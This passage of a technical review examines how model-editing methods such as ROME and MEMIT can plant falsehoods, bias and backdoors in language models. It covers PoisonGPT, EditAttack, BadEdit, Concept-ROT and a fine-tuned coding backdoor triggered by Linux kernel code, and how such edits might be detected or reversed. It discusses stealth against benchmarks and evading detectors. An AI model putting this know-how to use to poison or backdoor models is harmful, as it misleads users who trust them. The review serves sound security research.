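Some early failures came from ROME's original code rather than the method itself. In *Rebuilding ROME*, Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024) investigated why a single edit occasionally made a model repeat one word endlessly, and found that the code didn't match the published formula. The formula uses the averaged key throughout, but the code used the key from the bare prompt in some places. The divisor (C⁻¹k)ᵀk is always positive when both k's are the same key, but it can come close to zero when they differ, which probably explains why some edits added enormous numbers to the matrix.

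The corrected version, r-ROME, uses the averaged key everywhere. After 5,000 consecutive edits to GPT-J, the new answer was more probable than the true one in 97.9% of cases, compared with 62.4% with the original code. The fix also helps an attacker, because tampering is immediately obvious when a model repeats one word.

MEMIT, from some of the same researchers as ROME, writes many facts together. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, begin by finding, for each fact, the hidden state that would produce the new answer. They then spread the necessary change about equally over several layers, six in the case of GPT-J. In each layer, the change to W is

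Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Here K₁ holds the keys of the new facts, and R holds the differences between that layer's target values and its current outputs for those keys. Unlike ROME, which makes each key return exactly the new value, MEMIT balances errors on the new facts against errors on the old ones. With the numbers from the first example, this formula would move the output for k only halfway to the new value, from (1,0) to (2,1).

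That compromise helps when there are many edits. In the same experiments, ROME worked well for up to 10 successive edits to GPT-J but had begun to degrade by 32. After 10,000 edits, the new answer was more probable than the true one in 98.9% of cases with MEMIT and 50.2% with ROME. With only a few edits, ROME still handled rewording better. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that when researchers apply edits one after another, ROME loses almost three times as many earlier edits as MEMIT, although more of MEMIT's edits fail in the first place. Researchers still use MEMIT as a reference method, and *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (October 2026) takes it as the representative of its family.

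*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) adds a stricter safeguard. It multiplies the change Δ to the weights W by a projection matrix P, which removes any part of the change that would act on K₀, a sample of keys from existing knowledge. This makes ΔPK₀ = 0, so (W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀, and the outputs for those keys stay the same however large the edit is. In practice the guarantee is approximate, because real keys rarely leave any direction completely unused, so *AlphaEdit* treats directions that the sample barely uses as if they were unused. The sample also covers only 100,000 facts from Wikipedia.

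After 2,000 edits to GPT-J, the true answer for similar subjects was still more probable than the false one in 75.5% of cases with AlphaEdit and 63.6% with MEMIT, down from about 83% before editing. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) repeated the experiment and got almost the same AlphaEdit score, 75.7%. It also found that performance deteriorated after around 5,000 edits. An attacker planting one falsehood would never reach that limit, and would benefit from a method designed to leave outputs for ordinary text unchanged.

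*Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes a different method, MEND. It starts from the gradient, the direction in which ordinary fine-tuning would move the weights to make the new answer more likely. For each token, the gradient of a weight matrix is a column multiplied by a row. Small auxiliary networks transform that column and row into another pair, whose product becomes the edit. Training these networks on example edits can take up to a day on one graphics card for a model with more than 10 billion weights, but each edit afterwards takes a fraction of a second. MEND's changes don't follow ROME's formula, so an inspector who looked only for that formula could miss them.

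Some recent methods leave the original weights unchanged. MEMOIR (Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues, 2025) stores edits in an additional memory layer and turns it on only when a prompt resembles an edited one. This keeps later edits from overwriting earlier ones in the same matrix. The method is less suited to a hidden attack, because anyone comparing the model's structure with that of its declared parent would see the extra layer.

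### PoisonGPT

Meng and colleagues warned in their first paper that people could use direct editing to add malicious misinformation to a model. In the PoisonGPT demonstration of July 2023, Huynh and Hardouin showed how someone might distribute such a model. Their edited GPT-J-6B answered that Yuri Gagarin was the first man to land on the moon, but it answered a different question correctly. In their scenario, a school downloads the model for a history chatbot, and a student who asks about the moon landing gets the false answer.

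They needed the lookalike account, "EleuterAI", because Hugging Face allows only EleutherAI's administrators to upload to the real one. After Hugging Face disabled the fake repository, they directed people who wanted to test the model to a copy under their company's name. Hugging Face disabled the repository after their public admission, so this is not evidence that the site could have found the edit itself. They also did not describe any scan for edits that the model had passed.

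To support their claim that evaluation can hardly detect such an edit, they tested the original and edited models on ToxiGen, a benchmark for recognising toxic statements about groups of people. The two models' accuracy differed by 0.1 percentage points. A site that accepted the original based on this test would almost certainly have accepted the edited copy.

That result is unsurprising, since a test about toxic language is unlikely to involve the moon landing. But a more relevant benchmark might not do much better if the site looked only at the overall score. On a test of 1,000 history questions, one of them about the moon landing, an edit that made only that answer wrong would lower the score by 0.1 percentage points. If the site rejected every model with so small a difference, it would also reject many legitimate ones, because harmless changes such as storing the weights at lower precision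 can shift a score by as much. Huynh and Hardouin similarly note that it is difficult to balance missed attacks against false alarms.

Comparing the two models' answers question by question would be more sensitive, because the changed answer would show even if the total score barely moved. But detection would depend on how the question was worded. The edit attached Gagarin's name to the phrase "first man who landed on the moon", and ROME works in one direction, so a question about what Neil Armstrong did in 1969 might well have received a correct answer.

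PoisonGPT is good evidence that a benchmark score can miss a planted falsehood. It doesn't show whether a detector would have found the edit, because Huynh and Hardouin didn't try any. They didn't look for a rank-one change in the weights, examine the model's hidden states or compare its weights with those of the original GPT-J.

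## Repeating the attacks on newer models

Since PoisonGPT, researchers have tried similar attacks on newer models, with mixed results. Edits that plant a single false fact still work on models such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. BadEdit, which plants backdoors by editing a model, worked almost perfectly on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J but mostly failed when another group tried it on three newer models in 2026. That offers little protection, though, because attackers can still plant backdoors in the same models by fine-tuning them.

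### Planting false facts

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested editing as an attack on Llama 3 8B, two versions of Mistral 7B, Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B in *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*. They describe all five as aligned, meaning that developers had trained them further to behave acceptably. PoisonGPT was an edited version of GPT-J, which had no such training, so it could not show whether the training would interfere with an edit.

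The EditAttack dataset contains falsehoods elicited from a language model with jailbreak prompts and checked by human reviewers and GPT-4. Some contradict common knowledge, such as the claim that vaccines contain microchips. Others use technical terms from medicine, biology, chemistry, geology or physics. Each falsehood comes with three questions: a direct one ("What do vaccines contain?"), a reworded one, and one that tests an implication, for instance by using another name for the subject ("What do immunizations contain?"). The table shows how often the models gave the false answer after a ROME edit.

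| Model | Common knowledge, direct | Reworded | Implication | Technical, direct | Reworded | Implication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 90% | 70% | 72% | 52% | 47% | 29% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 85% | 40% | 55% | 83% | 43% | 17% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 73% | 54% | 53% | 58% | 49% | 13% |
| Alpaca 7B | 45% | 32% | 23% | 53% | 38% | 6% |
| Vicuna 7B | 75% | 47% | 49% | 80% | 61% | 13% |

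Before the edits, the models gave these false answers to at most 5% of the direct questions, so the edits caused most of the false answers that followed, and safety training did not prevent them.

Chen and colleagues conclude that technical falsehoods are generally harder to plant. With ROME, that is true of Llama 3, but Alpaca and Vicuna gave the false answer to direct questions more often when the falsehood was technical. The difference is consistent on the implication questions, where technical falsehoods succeeded no more than 29% of the time. A user who calls the subject by another name may therefore still get the right answer.

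Ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer did about as well as ROME on Llama 3 for direct questions about common knowledge (88%) and better on implications (86%). On Mistral v0.2 it scored only 35% on the direct questions. An attacker can pick whichever method works best on a given model, so a detector that recognises only ROME would be easy to avoid. Chen and colleagues also tried putting the falsehood in the prompt, which worked best on four of the five models. But this leaves the weights unchanged, so it doesn't help an attacker who can only distribute a tampered model.

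### What the published success rates measure

Papers on editing often report higher success rates than these, partly because of how they score answers. In the usual test, the researcher gives the model the earlier tokens of the target answer when checking each next one, so one mistake can't lead to others. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) compares this test with one closer to real use. The figures below are for single ROME edits to Llama 3 8B.

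| Dataset | Usual scoring | Scoring closer to real use |
|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 99.9% | 87.7% |
| ZsRE | 99.6% | 82.0% |
| QAEdit | 98.7% | 69.1% |

The gap was much larger for GRACE, another editing method, which fell from 99.9% to 3.6% on ZsRE. A replication that used the usual scoring could therefore report success for an attack that would fail when someone chatted with the model.

ROME's lower figures are still high enough for an attacker, who can test an edit before uploading the model.

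The best evidence on single edits to Qwen2.5 comes from Youssef, Zhao and colleagues' *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025). They used ROME and its corrected version, r-ROME, to collect 100 successful edits for each of 31 kinds of fact on Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and the two older GPT models. ROME evidently works on Qwen2.5 for a wide range of facts, but the success rate is unknown because they kept only the edits that worked.

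Results can look very different when many facts are edited at once. *EAMET* (2025) reports that, with 10,000 facts edited together, ROME scored 0% on Qwen2.5 7B and MEMIT scored 93.8% on Llama 3 8B. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025), though otherwise sceptical of such success, reports 98.2% for MEMIT on Llama 3 8B with 2,000 facts edited in batches of 100. ROME's inventors never meant it for thousands of edits, so its 0% score is not evidence that Qwen2.5 resists a PoisonGPT-style attack.

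### One biased sentence

Chen and colleagues also planted biased sentences, such as a statement that the poor performer in maths is female. They then described two new students, a girl and a boy, and asked for the gender of the one who was bad at maths. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. After ROME edits of this kind, the share of Llama 3's answers that matched the planted bias rose from 44% to 92% for gender and from 15% to 100% for race.

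To test whether the bias spread, the experiment used BBQ, a standard set of questions about social groups. Llama 3 answered the questions after one sentence had been planted, and the results were averaged over five such sentences. Sentences about gender raised its bias score from 63.8% to 86.4% on gender questions, from 29.6% to 51.1% on race and from 59.9% to 76.0% on sexual orientation, but did not raise it on disability.

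Chen and colleagues call this a catastrophic loss of fairness, but a simpler explanation may be that the edits taught the model to guess whenever a question offers two people, without making it much more prejudiced. Their score counts any answer other than "unknown" as biased, and each of these edits replaces "unknown" with the name of a group. Planting a sentence about race raised the gender score to 89.6%, more than planting one about gender did, which fits the simpler explanation particularly well. Counting how often the guesses matched a stereotype would help distinguish the two explanations.

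### How stealthy the edits were

To measure stealth, Chen and colleagues gave Llama 3 four general tests: yes-or-no questions (BoolQ), factual questions (NaturalQuestions), school maths (GSM8K), and judging whether one sentence follows from another (NLI). They compared the unedited model with copies that each had one malicious edit, and with copies that had a harmless edit correcting a false answer.

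The edits barely changed the scores. On BoolQ, where ROME had the largest effect, the unedited model scored 62.4%. The average was 61.1% after planting misinformation, 62.0% after planting bias and 59.9% after a harmless correction. Because the harmless correction lowered the score most, a lower score would not have distinguished the malicious edits.

Including harmless edits makes this a better test than PoisonGPT's single benchmark, which compared only a malicious copy with the original. But an inspector could do much more than run these four tests. For example, running BBQ on both the original and the suspect model would have exposed the bias edits. Llama 3's 99.6% on the maths test is also implausibly high for a model of its size, which makes the maths results weaker evidence.

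### BadEdit on newer models

A backdoor is harder to write into a model than a fact. ROME needs only one key for a fact because a fact has one subject, but a backdoor's trigger has to work in any sentence, and its hidden state changes with the words around it. *BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore adapts MEMIT to write several keys for the same trigger, along with the normal answers for text without it.

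They tested the method on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, mainly with a nonsense word as the trigger. Both models gave the attacker's chosen label to at least 99.9% of film reviews and news stories that contained the trigger. Accuracy on text without the trigger hardly changed. After fine-tuning on clean data, the backdoor still worked almost every time on GPT-2 XL and 85% to 89% of the time on GPT-J.

In a May 2026 survey of fine-tuning security, a different group, Li and colleagues, repeated the two classification tasks. They used the base versions of Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B, which had not been trained to follow instructions. They also tried three defences, applying each before the edit.

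- Vaccine trains the model on safety data while deliberately disturbing it, so that later changes should have less effect.
- BackdoorAlign trains it on harmful requests with safe answers, and adds a secret prefix that is meant to switch on safe behaviour.
- RepNoise trains it to turn its hidden states for harmful content into noise.

The table gives the attack success rate, with accuracy on clean text in brackets. The figures for BackdoorAlign are without the secret prefix, but the prefix made little difference.

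| Model and task | No defence | Vaccine | BackdoorAlign | RepNoise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, reviews | 20.7% (61.7%) | 40.0% (49.3%) | 2.9% (50.0%) | 4.5% (51.8%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, news | 0% (28.7%) | 12.5% (34.7%) | 14.8% (34.1%) | 0% (38.9%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B, reviews | 1.7% (49.9%) | 19.0% (56.3%) | 1.0% (53.8%) | 0.9% (48.6%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B, news | 40.0% (32.3%) | 9.5% (12.6%) | 0% (21.6%) | 40.0% (26.9%) |
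| Qwen3 4B, reviews | 10.9% (81.9%) | 3.6% (87.0%) | 7.1% (86.6%) | 4.9% (89.4%) |
| Qwen3 4B, news | 0% (51.5%) | 0% (55.1%) | 0% (52.7%) | 0% (68.9%) |

Without a defence, the attack had a noticeable effect in three of the six settings and almost none in the others. Its best result, 40%, was far below the original results.

That 40% may also rest on very few examples. The success rate covers only texts that the model labelled correctly without the trigger and whose correct label was not already the one the attacker wanted. Llama 3.2 3B labelled less than a third of the news stories correctly (guessing among the four topics would get a quarter right), so few stories may have qualified.

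BackdoorAlign was the most reliable defence. It lowered the attack's success rate in all three settings where the attack had worked, but raised the rate from zero in another. Vaccine almost doubled the rate for Llama 3.2 1B on reviews, while RepNoise helped with reviews but not with news. The defences' benefits were clearest on Qwen3, where accuracy didn't suffer. On the Llama models, some of the apparent protection came with accuracy at or below chance, so the defence may simply have damaged the model. The mixed results are unsurprising because all three defences were built to resist the gradual weight changes of later fine-tuning, not a direct edit.

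### Why BadEdit may have failed

Li and colleagues suggest that the effect of editing two layers fades before it reaches the output because current models have more layers. They did not test this possible explanation, for example by editing more layers.

The number of layers is a poor explanation, because the three newer models have 16, 28 and 36 layers, while GPT-2 XL has 48. All three are also smaller than GPT-J, so size is no better an explanation. BadEdit had already reached success rates of 92% to 100% across four tasks by editing just two layers of Llama 2 7B and 13B.

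The settings are at least as likely to be the cause of a failed attack. In the original BadEdit experiments, edits to the earliest and last layers of GPT-2 XL worked much less well than edits to the middle layers. With the common word "beautiful" as the trigger, the success rate on reviews was 0% when the researchers made the edit in two batches and 92% when they used five. Someone who had tried only two batches might have concluded that the attack doesn't work on GPT-2 XL.

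Li and colleagues report results for one choice of layers per model. They compared these results with the published figures for GPT-2 but did not run their own code on it. If their code had worked on GPT-2 XL and then failed on Qwen3, the difference between the models would be a more convincing explanation for the failure. Without that test, an unsuitable choice of layers or a fault in their adaptation could have produced the same results.

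In another experiment in the survey, Li and colleagues repeated a fine-tuning attack meant to make models negative about a named politician. The models instead gave positive answers about 70% of the time and never gave negative ones. The attack failed completely by its intended measure, but it still changed the models' behaviour a great deal. Li and colleagues think this may have happened because they used a newer language model than the original researchers did to generate the training examples, or a different one to judge the answers.

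Other work suggests that editing can still plant backdoors in more recent models. *Concept-ROT* (2024) describes editing safety-trained models so that a whole subject, such as computer science or ancient civilisations, acts as the trigger. When the subject comes up, the model answers harmful questions it would normally refuse. According to the paper, this works about as well as earlier edits that tied single words to fixed outputs. Searching prompts for odd words would not reveal such a trigger.

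The security company Synacktiv began a three-part series on the same kind of attack in October 2025. Trodet (2025), in *LLM Poisoning [1/3]*, planned to edit an open model with 7 to 12 billion weights so that a chosen trigger leads to insecure code, and to end the series with a complete poisoning tool. In the first part, Trodet ran causal tracing on Llama 3.1 8B with a sentence about the company's home country. The result resembled GPT-2 XL's, which suggests that newer models recall facts in a broadly similar way. But the result comes from one sentence, and Hase and colleagues found that tracing is a poor guide to where an edit will work, so it doesn't show that a backdoor edit would succeed.

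### Backdoors planted by fine-tuning

The models in the BadEdit re-test are vulnerable to another backdoor attack, EmbedX, which combines fine-tuning with changes to the input vectors of certain tokens. Li and colleagues tried it on the same three models and two tasks. It succeeded on every test in all 18 configurations, and clean accuracy was between 90% and 96%. The models could evidently learn to link a trigger to a label, so BadEdit's failure has more to do with how it tries to write that link.

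Fine-tuning attacks can fail too. Earlier research found that a backdoor planted in one language spread to others, with success rates generally above 90%, but Li and colleagues saw no transfer in 24 tests on the three small models. In another experiment, they trained models to run malicious commands when a phrase appeared. When half the training examples were poisoned, the attack always worked, but Llama 3.2 3B also ran the commands on every clean prompt, which would make the backdoor easy to notice. When about a sixth of the examples were poisoned, success ranged from 90% on Llama 3.2 1B to zero on Qwen3 4B.

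The clearest demonstration on larger models comes from the security company AISLE. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* (Mada, July 2026) describes fine-tuning five open-weight coding models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM, with 8 billion to 117 billion weights, using LoRA adapters. The models were trained to fix bugs in any code they were given, but to also add a harmless line that printed "Hacked" when the code came from the Linux kernel. Code from other operating systems' kernels was not supposed to trigger the extra line.

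Mada tested each model on 941 prompts. All five added the line on each of the 613 kernel prompts and on none of the 328 others, and they still fixed the bugs. Most of the kernel prompts came from four files that Mada had kept out of the training data, so the models had learned to recognise kernel code in general rather than just memorising examples. Training took between 14 minutes and a few hours on one graphics card and cost about $30.

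AISLE ran this test itself, and it sells a security product for organisations that run open models themselves. The tests were also narrow, since every prompt asked for a security fix. Even if the prompts were representative, zero false activations in 328 prompts would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.9%. Mada argues that a reviewer would approve the altered patches because they fix the bug, but did not test this with reviewers. A line that prints "Hacked" is also hard to miss. A real attacker would want the model to plant a subtle vulnerability, and it might be harder to train a model to do that reliably.

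Still, the same result on five models from four companies is strong evidence that a newer design alone does not prevent a backdoor. Three of the five use a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel MLP blocks. The editing experiments on Llama, Mistral and Qwen all used dense models, which apply every MLP block to every token. A change to one expert's matrix would affect only the tokens that pass through that expert, so ROME's results on dense models may not apply directly to mixture-of-experts models.

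### What a replication has to produce

A successful demonstration, such as the live edits the Brno team planned to perform at DevConf.CZ, can show that an attack works on a given model, but building and testing a detector requires a collection of models. The most useful collection is one of matched pairs, in which a tampered model and a clean one are otherwise identical, down to the numerical precision of the stored weights. Without that match, a detector may learn to recognise an irrelevant difference, such as the software that saved the file.

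The pairs have to come from newer models because edits do not leave the same traces in every model. Youssef and colleagues found that in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, more than 80% of the rows in the matrix that ROME adds point in the same direction. In Llama 3, the rows divide about equally between two opposite directions. A detector that relied on the pattern in the GPT models would catch edits in those models but miss them in Llama 3.

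The collection also needs several editing methods, with at least one held back from the detector's training to test it on an unfamiliar attack. Youssef and colleagues included MEND, MEMIT, AlphaEdit and the two versions of ROME. Fine-tuning some of the edited models afterwards would also be realistic, since an attacker may do so to hide the edit.

A study of whether newer models resist an attack needs to count failed edits as well as successful ones. It also needs to record the settings for each attempt and include a run on an older model where the attack is known to succeed. Youssef and colleagues had good reason to leave out failed edits, because a detector's main task is to find edits that work.

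Harmless edits are necessary as controls, as in Chen and colleagues' stealth test. If every edited model in a collection is malicious, a detector that responds to any edit will appear to recognise malicious ones, and in use it would flag every model in which a company had corrected an outdated fact. The harmless edits should use the same methods as the malicious ones and cover similar subjects. The controls should also include models with ordinary fine-tuning, because most customised models will have had it.

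The clean models also have to differ from one another. One person can make thousands of edited copies of Llama 3 in a few days, but they all share one original, and testing a detector on that original thousands of times doesn't measure its false positive rate on other models. Showing that this rate is no more than 0.1% would therefore take roughly 3,000 different clean models.

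## Classifiers that judge whether a stated fact was edited

In *Has this Fact been Edited?*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2024) introduced the task of deciding whether a model's answer comes from its original training or from a later edit. They posted the paper in May 2024 and published it in 2025 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. Their detector takes one prompt at a time, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and labels the model's answer as edited or unedited, but it does not classify the model as a whole.

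### How the classifier works

The detector uses two kinds of features recorded while the model processes the prompt. The first is the last layer's hidden state at the prompt's last token, which contains the information used to predict the answer. The second is the 1,000 highest next-token probabilities, which show how confident the model is. Confidence helps identify edits because ROME and MEMIT make a model unusually confident in edited answers. MEND raises confidence in unedited facts too, and MALMEN changes confidence only slightly.

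A learning algorithm called AdaBoost turns these features into a verdict by combining many decision trees, each of which may be a poor classifier by itself. All training examples start with the same weight. After building a tree, the algorithm finds the share ε of the total weight that belongs to the examples the tree got wrong, and gives the tree a vote of

α = ln((1 − ε) / ε)

It then multiplies the weights of those examples by e^α, which gives them more influence on the next tree. A tree with an error of 20% has a vote of ln 4, or about 1.39, and the examples it misclassified count four times as much in the next round. A tree that is right half the time has a vote of zero. The final label is the one with the larger total vote.

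Youssef and colleagues tested this in 16 settings, combining four editing methods (ROME, MEMIT, MEND and MALMEN), two models (GPT-2 XL and GPT-J) and two datasets (CounterFact and ZsRE, a set of factual questions). They made 1,000 edits in each setting and kept those that also worked on a reworded prompt, which left 127 to 878 per setting. They trained each classifier on 63 edited and 63 unedited facts, then tested it on different facts, half of them edited.

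They also trained classifiers on the same two groups of facts using features from the models before editing. These did no better than guessing, so the main results don't come from a difference in subject matter between the groups.

### Results by editing method

Recall is the true positive rate, and precision is the share of the classifier's flags that are correct. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Each cell gives precision, recall and F1 in percent for a classifier that uses both kinds of features.

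| Method | GPT-J, ZsRE | GPT-J, CounterFact | GPT-2 XL, ZsRE | GPT-2 XL, CounterFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.6 / 97.4 / 98.0 | 91.2 / 90.2 / 90.7 | 95.0 / 98.2 / 96.6 | 91.8 / 93.6 / 92.7 |
| MEMIT | 87.7 / 89.8 / 88.7 | 79.0 / 76.7 / 77.9 | 77.7 / 70.9 / 74.2 | 76.0 / 73.2 / 74.5 |
| MEND | 78.4 / 84.6 / 81.4 | 59.9 / 58.8 / 59.4 | 67.0 / 78.9 / 72.5 | 55.1 / 52.2 / 53.6 |
| MALMEN | 76.6 / 75.3 / 76.0 | 62.0 / 62.0 / 62.0 | 69.8 / 71.0 / 70.4 | 68.2 / 67.2 / 67.7 |

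The classifier clearly recognises ROME edits and does fairly well with MEMIT. Its results for MEND and MALMEN are weaker than they look, because half the test facts are edited, so flagging every fact would give an F1 of 67%, with 50% precision and 100% recall.

Using the probabilities alone, for example, raised the F1 for detecting MEND edits to GPT-J on CounterFact from 59.4% to 76.5%. But the precision was 63.5% and the recall 96.1%, which implies that the classifier also flagged about 55% of the unedited facts as edited.

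The classifier needs little training data. Using probabilities alone, it reached an F1 of 94.5% on ROME edits to GPT-J with ZsRE after training on 10 examples, and 96.2% with 300. For MEMIT, the F1 was 85.4% with 50 examples and 87.2% with 300. Using the top 10 probabilities instead of the top 1,000 usually made little difference, so the method could also work through a commercial interface that reveals only the top 10.

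### Other facts and related models

Someone who downloads a suspect model has no list of its edited facts to train on. Youssef and colleagues therefore trained the classifier on their own edits to GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, then applied it to edited versions of two related models, GPT-JT and GPT2-XL-LIMA, which other people had fine-tuned to follow instructions. For ROME, the F1 score stayed between 91% and 95%. The largest drop, from 88.7% to 79.4%, was for MEMIT with GPT-J and the ZsRE dataset.

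This is encouraging because an auditor can make as many practice edits to a public model as needed. But GPT-JT and GPT2-XL-LIMA were edited after they were fine-tuned, so the experiment doesn't cover an attacker who edits a model and then fine-tunes it to hide the edit.

In a harder version, both the model and the dataset differed from those in training. F1 was still 83% to 91% for ROME and 70% to 77% for MEMIT. For MALMEN, it fell to 25.9% on GPT-JT and 6.8% on GPT2-XL-LIMA when the classifier was trained on ZsRE and tested on CounterFact edits.

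Another test paired each edited fact with an unedited one that had the same answer, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Berlin" and "Marlene Dietrich was born in Berlin". For MEMIT edits to GPT-J on the ZsRE dataset, F1 fell from 88.7% to 71.3%. Recall stayed at 91.1%, so the classifier must have flagged about 64% of the unedited facts as edited. Apparently, it had partly learned to recognise answers that often appeared in edits. An auditor who asked several questions with the same answer could therefore get many false alarms.

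All these tests assume that the auditor knows which editing method the attacker used. Youssef and colleagues left for future work how to detect edits made by unknown methods or by fine-tuning, and how to tell whether a model has been edited at all.

### Telling harmful edits from harmless ones

In *Identifying Knowledge Editing Types in Large Language Models*, Li, Song and colleagues (2024) tried to identify the kind of edit as well. Their dataset has one harmless category, factual updates, and four harmful ones: misinformation, offensive content, bias, and advice that encourages bad behaviour. It has 1,432 examples, including a sixth category for unedited questions.

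They edited newer models than Youssef and colleagues did, namely Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 2 13B and Qwen2.5 7B, along with GPT-2 XL. Of their three editing methods, FT-M fine-tunes a single MLP layer, GRACE stores edits in an added lookup table, and UnKE rewrites part of a layer to hold longer answers. They didn't use ROME or MEMIT.

Five of Li and colleagues' eight classifiers used hidden states. The other three were meant for closed models and used BERT, a 2018 language model that is good at classifying text, to process the question and the answer. Two of these also used the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Only a closed model's developer can edit its weights, so they simulated the closed setting by ignoring the internals of the same four open models.

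The average F1 was 0.745. The best was 0.861, from a BERT classifier on Llama 3.1 with FT-M edits. These scores are well above chance for six categories.

The classifiers' scores barely depended on whether the edits had worked. UnKE changed the answer as intended for only 2.1% of the edited questions on Llama 2 and 1.4% on GPT-2 XL, no better than GPT-2 XL did before editing. Yet a simple classifier using hidden states scored 0.819 on Llama 2 and 0.809 on GPT-2 XL. Li and colleagues conclude that even failed edits leave traces that reveal what the attacker intended.

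A simpler explanation is that the classifiers were sorting the questions by subject. The factual updates answered questions like which position Cadwalader Evans held, while the harmful edits answered questions like how to teach noisy neighbours a lesson. A classifier can distinguish these without detecting any sign of an edit. The BERT classifier that was given only text, without probabilities, still scored 0.778 and 0.721 on the two models where UnKE had failed.

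Testing the classifiers on unedited models is therefore important, and most of them failed. The published scores for this test are averages over several categories, but only "unedited" can be correct, so even a perfect classifier could score far below 1. The corrected scores imply that the classifiers wrongly labelled more than 70% of the questions as edited in 20 of 24 combinations of model, training method and classifier. The best result came from a BERT classifier trained on FT-M edits to Llama 3.1, which labelled about 99% correctly.

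The classifiers had mixed results on editing methods they had not been trained on. A classifier using hidden states from Llama 3.1 scored 0.842 on FT-M edits, but only 0.342 on GRACE edits after training on FT-M edits. The BERT classifiers often did better, with scores up to about 0.80, possibly because the wording of a question is the same whichever method edits the answer.

These classifiers might still help sort answers that someone already knows to be edited, but they are poor evidence that software can judge an editor's intentions.

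### Follow-ups on newer models

Mao, Lin and colleagues (2026) repeated the detection experiment in *EditRisk-Bench* and again found that a classifier could recognise ROME and MEMIT edits with high accuracy. They also report that such classifiers need training for each editing method and generalise poorly to new ones. In the same study, ROME made Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B give the planted answer about 99% of the time, but the detection results cover only GPT-2 XL.

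In *How to Make LLMs Forget*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested a detector on Llama 3.1 8B that used only the top 10 next-token probabilities and reached an F1 of 83%. However, the false facts were in hidden text added to the prompt, and the model's weights were unchanged. The unedited prompts had no added text, so the detector may have learned only how extra context affects the model's confidence.

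Classifiers may do worse at detecting ROME edits on newer models. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, compared the probability of the original answer before an edit with that of the false answer afterwards. With ROME, the averages were 0.045 before and 0.87 after on GPT-2 XL, a gap of 3.78 standard deviations, but 0.00002 and 0.0002 on Llama 3.2 3B, a gap of only 0.34. A classifier that relies on confidence would therefore have a much weaker signal on Llama.

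The Llama figures may be unreliable, though, because 0.0002 is implausibly low for an answer the edit is supposed to make the model give. Holmov and colleagues also found that switching off one fixed set of weights in the edited layer restored the model's preference for the original answer in 68% to 82% of unseen ROME edits, across GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5. Edits to the newer models evidently share something that a detector might learn to recognise.

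Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, trained a short sequence of input vectors that, when placed before a question, makes an edited model give the answer it gave before the edit. The sequence worked for 80% of unseen edits across GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, and a version made of ordinary text worked for 49%. An auditor could add the sequence and look for answers that change. But the same technique also improved the factual recall of unedited models by 54% in relative terms, so a changed answer would not prove that anyone had edited the fact.

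These classifiers contradict the Red Hat claim only for older models, since none of these follow-ups shows them working on ROME edits to Llama 3 or Qwen2.5.

### Which fact to ask about

Even an accurate classifier can detect an edit only if the auditor checks the altered fact, and it may also raise many false alarms. Suppose an auditor checks 10,000 facts in GPT-J, including 10 that an attacker changed with ROME. The CounterFact results imply a false positive rate of about 8.7%, so the classifier would catch nine of the edits and raise about 870 false alarms. At the ZsRE rates, it would catch nearly all ten and raise about 138 false alarms.

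An auditor who knows the right answers could find the model's false ones by asking it the questions. The classifier would then mainly help distinguish tampering from ordinary mistakes. It is more useful for answers that are hard to verify, but there are far too many of those to list.

With the original model, an auditor can narrow the search. Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, show how to recover the subject of an edit from the change in the weights. They present this as a privacy attack, since a developer may have used editing to remove personal data, but the same calculation could expose a planted falsehood. ROME's update is W' − W = Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where k is the key for the edited subject. Multiplying by C, which is symmetric, gives

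(W' − W)C = Λkᵀ

Every row of the result is a multiple of k. The auditor can run a list of candidate names through the original model, record the key for each, and pick the name whose key is closest in direction to k. This works because the key depends mainly on the name and only slightly on the rest of the sentence. For MEMIT, the rows are mixtures of several keys, and the rank of the matrix shows how many facts the editor changed.

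The next step is to find out what the edit changed about that subject. Sun and colleagues try a list of sentence templates and measure the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens and near zero when one token has almost all of it. They rank the templates by the fall in entropy after the edit, divided by the entropy that remains. A fall from 3 to 0.1 scores 29, while one from 3 to 2 scores 0.5. On Llama 3 8B, the method found more than 99% of the edited subjects in CounterFact, and the recovered prompts had a semantic similarity of 88% to the real ones.

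These results require the original weights, knowledge of the editing method, and a list of candidates that includes the edited subject. An attacker could also hide the subject by mixing decoys into the update, which Sun and colleagues propose as a way to protect private data. For an auditor without a list of candidates, a more promising approach is to start from the edited weights. Youssef and colleagues have inferred the planted answer from these weights without any prompt about the fact.

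## Finding and reversing an edit from the weights alone

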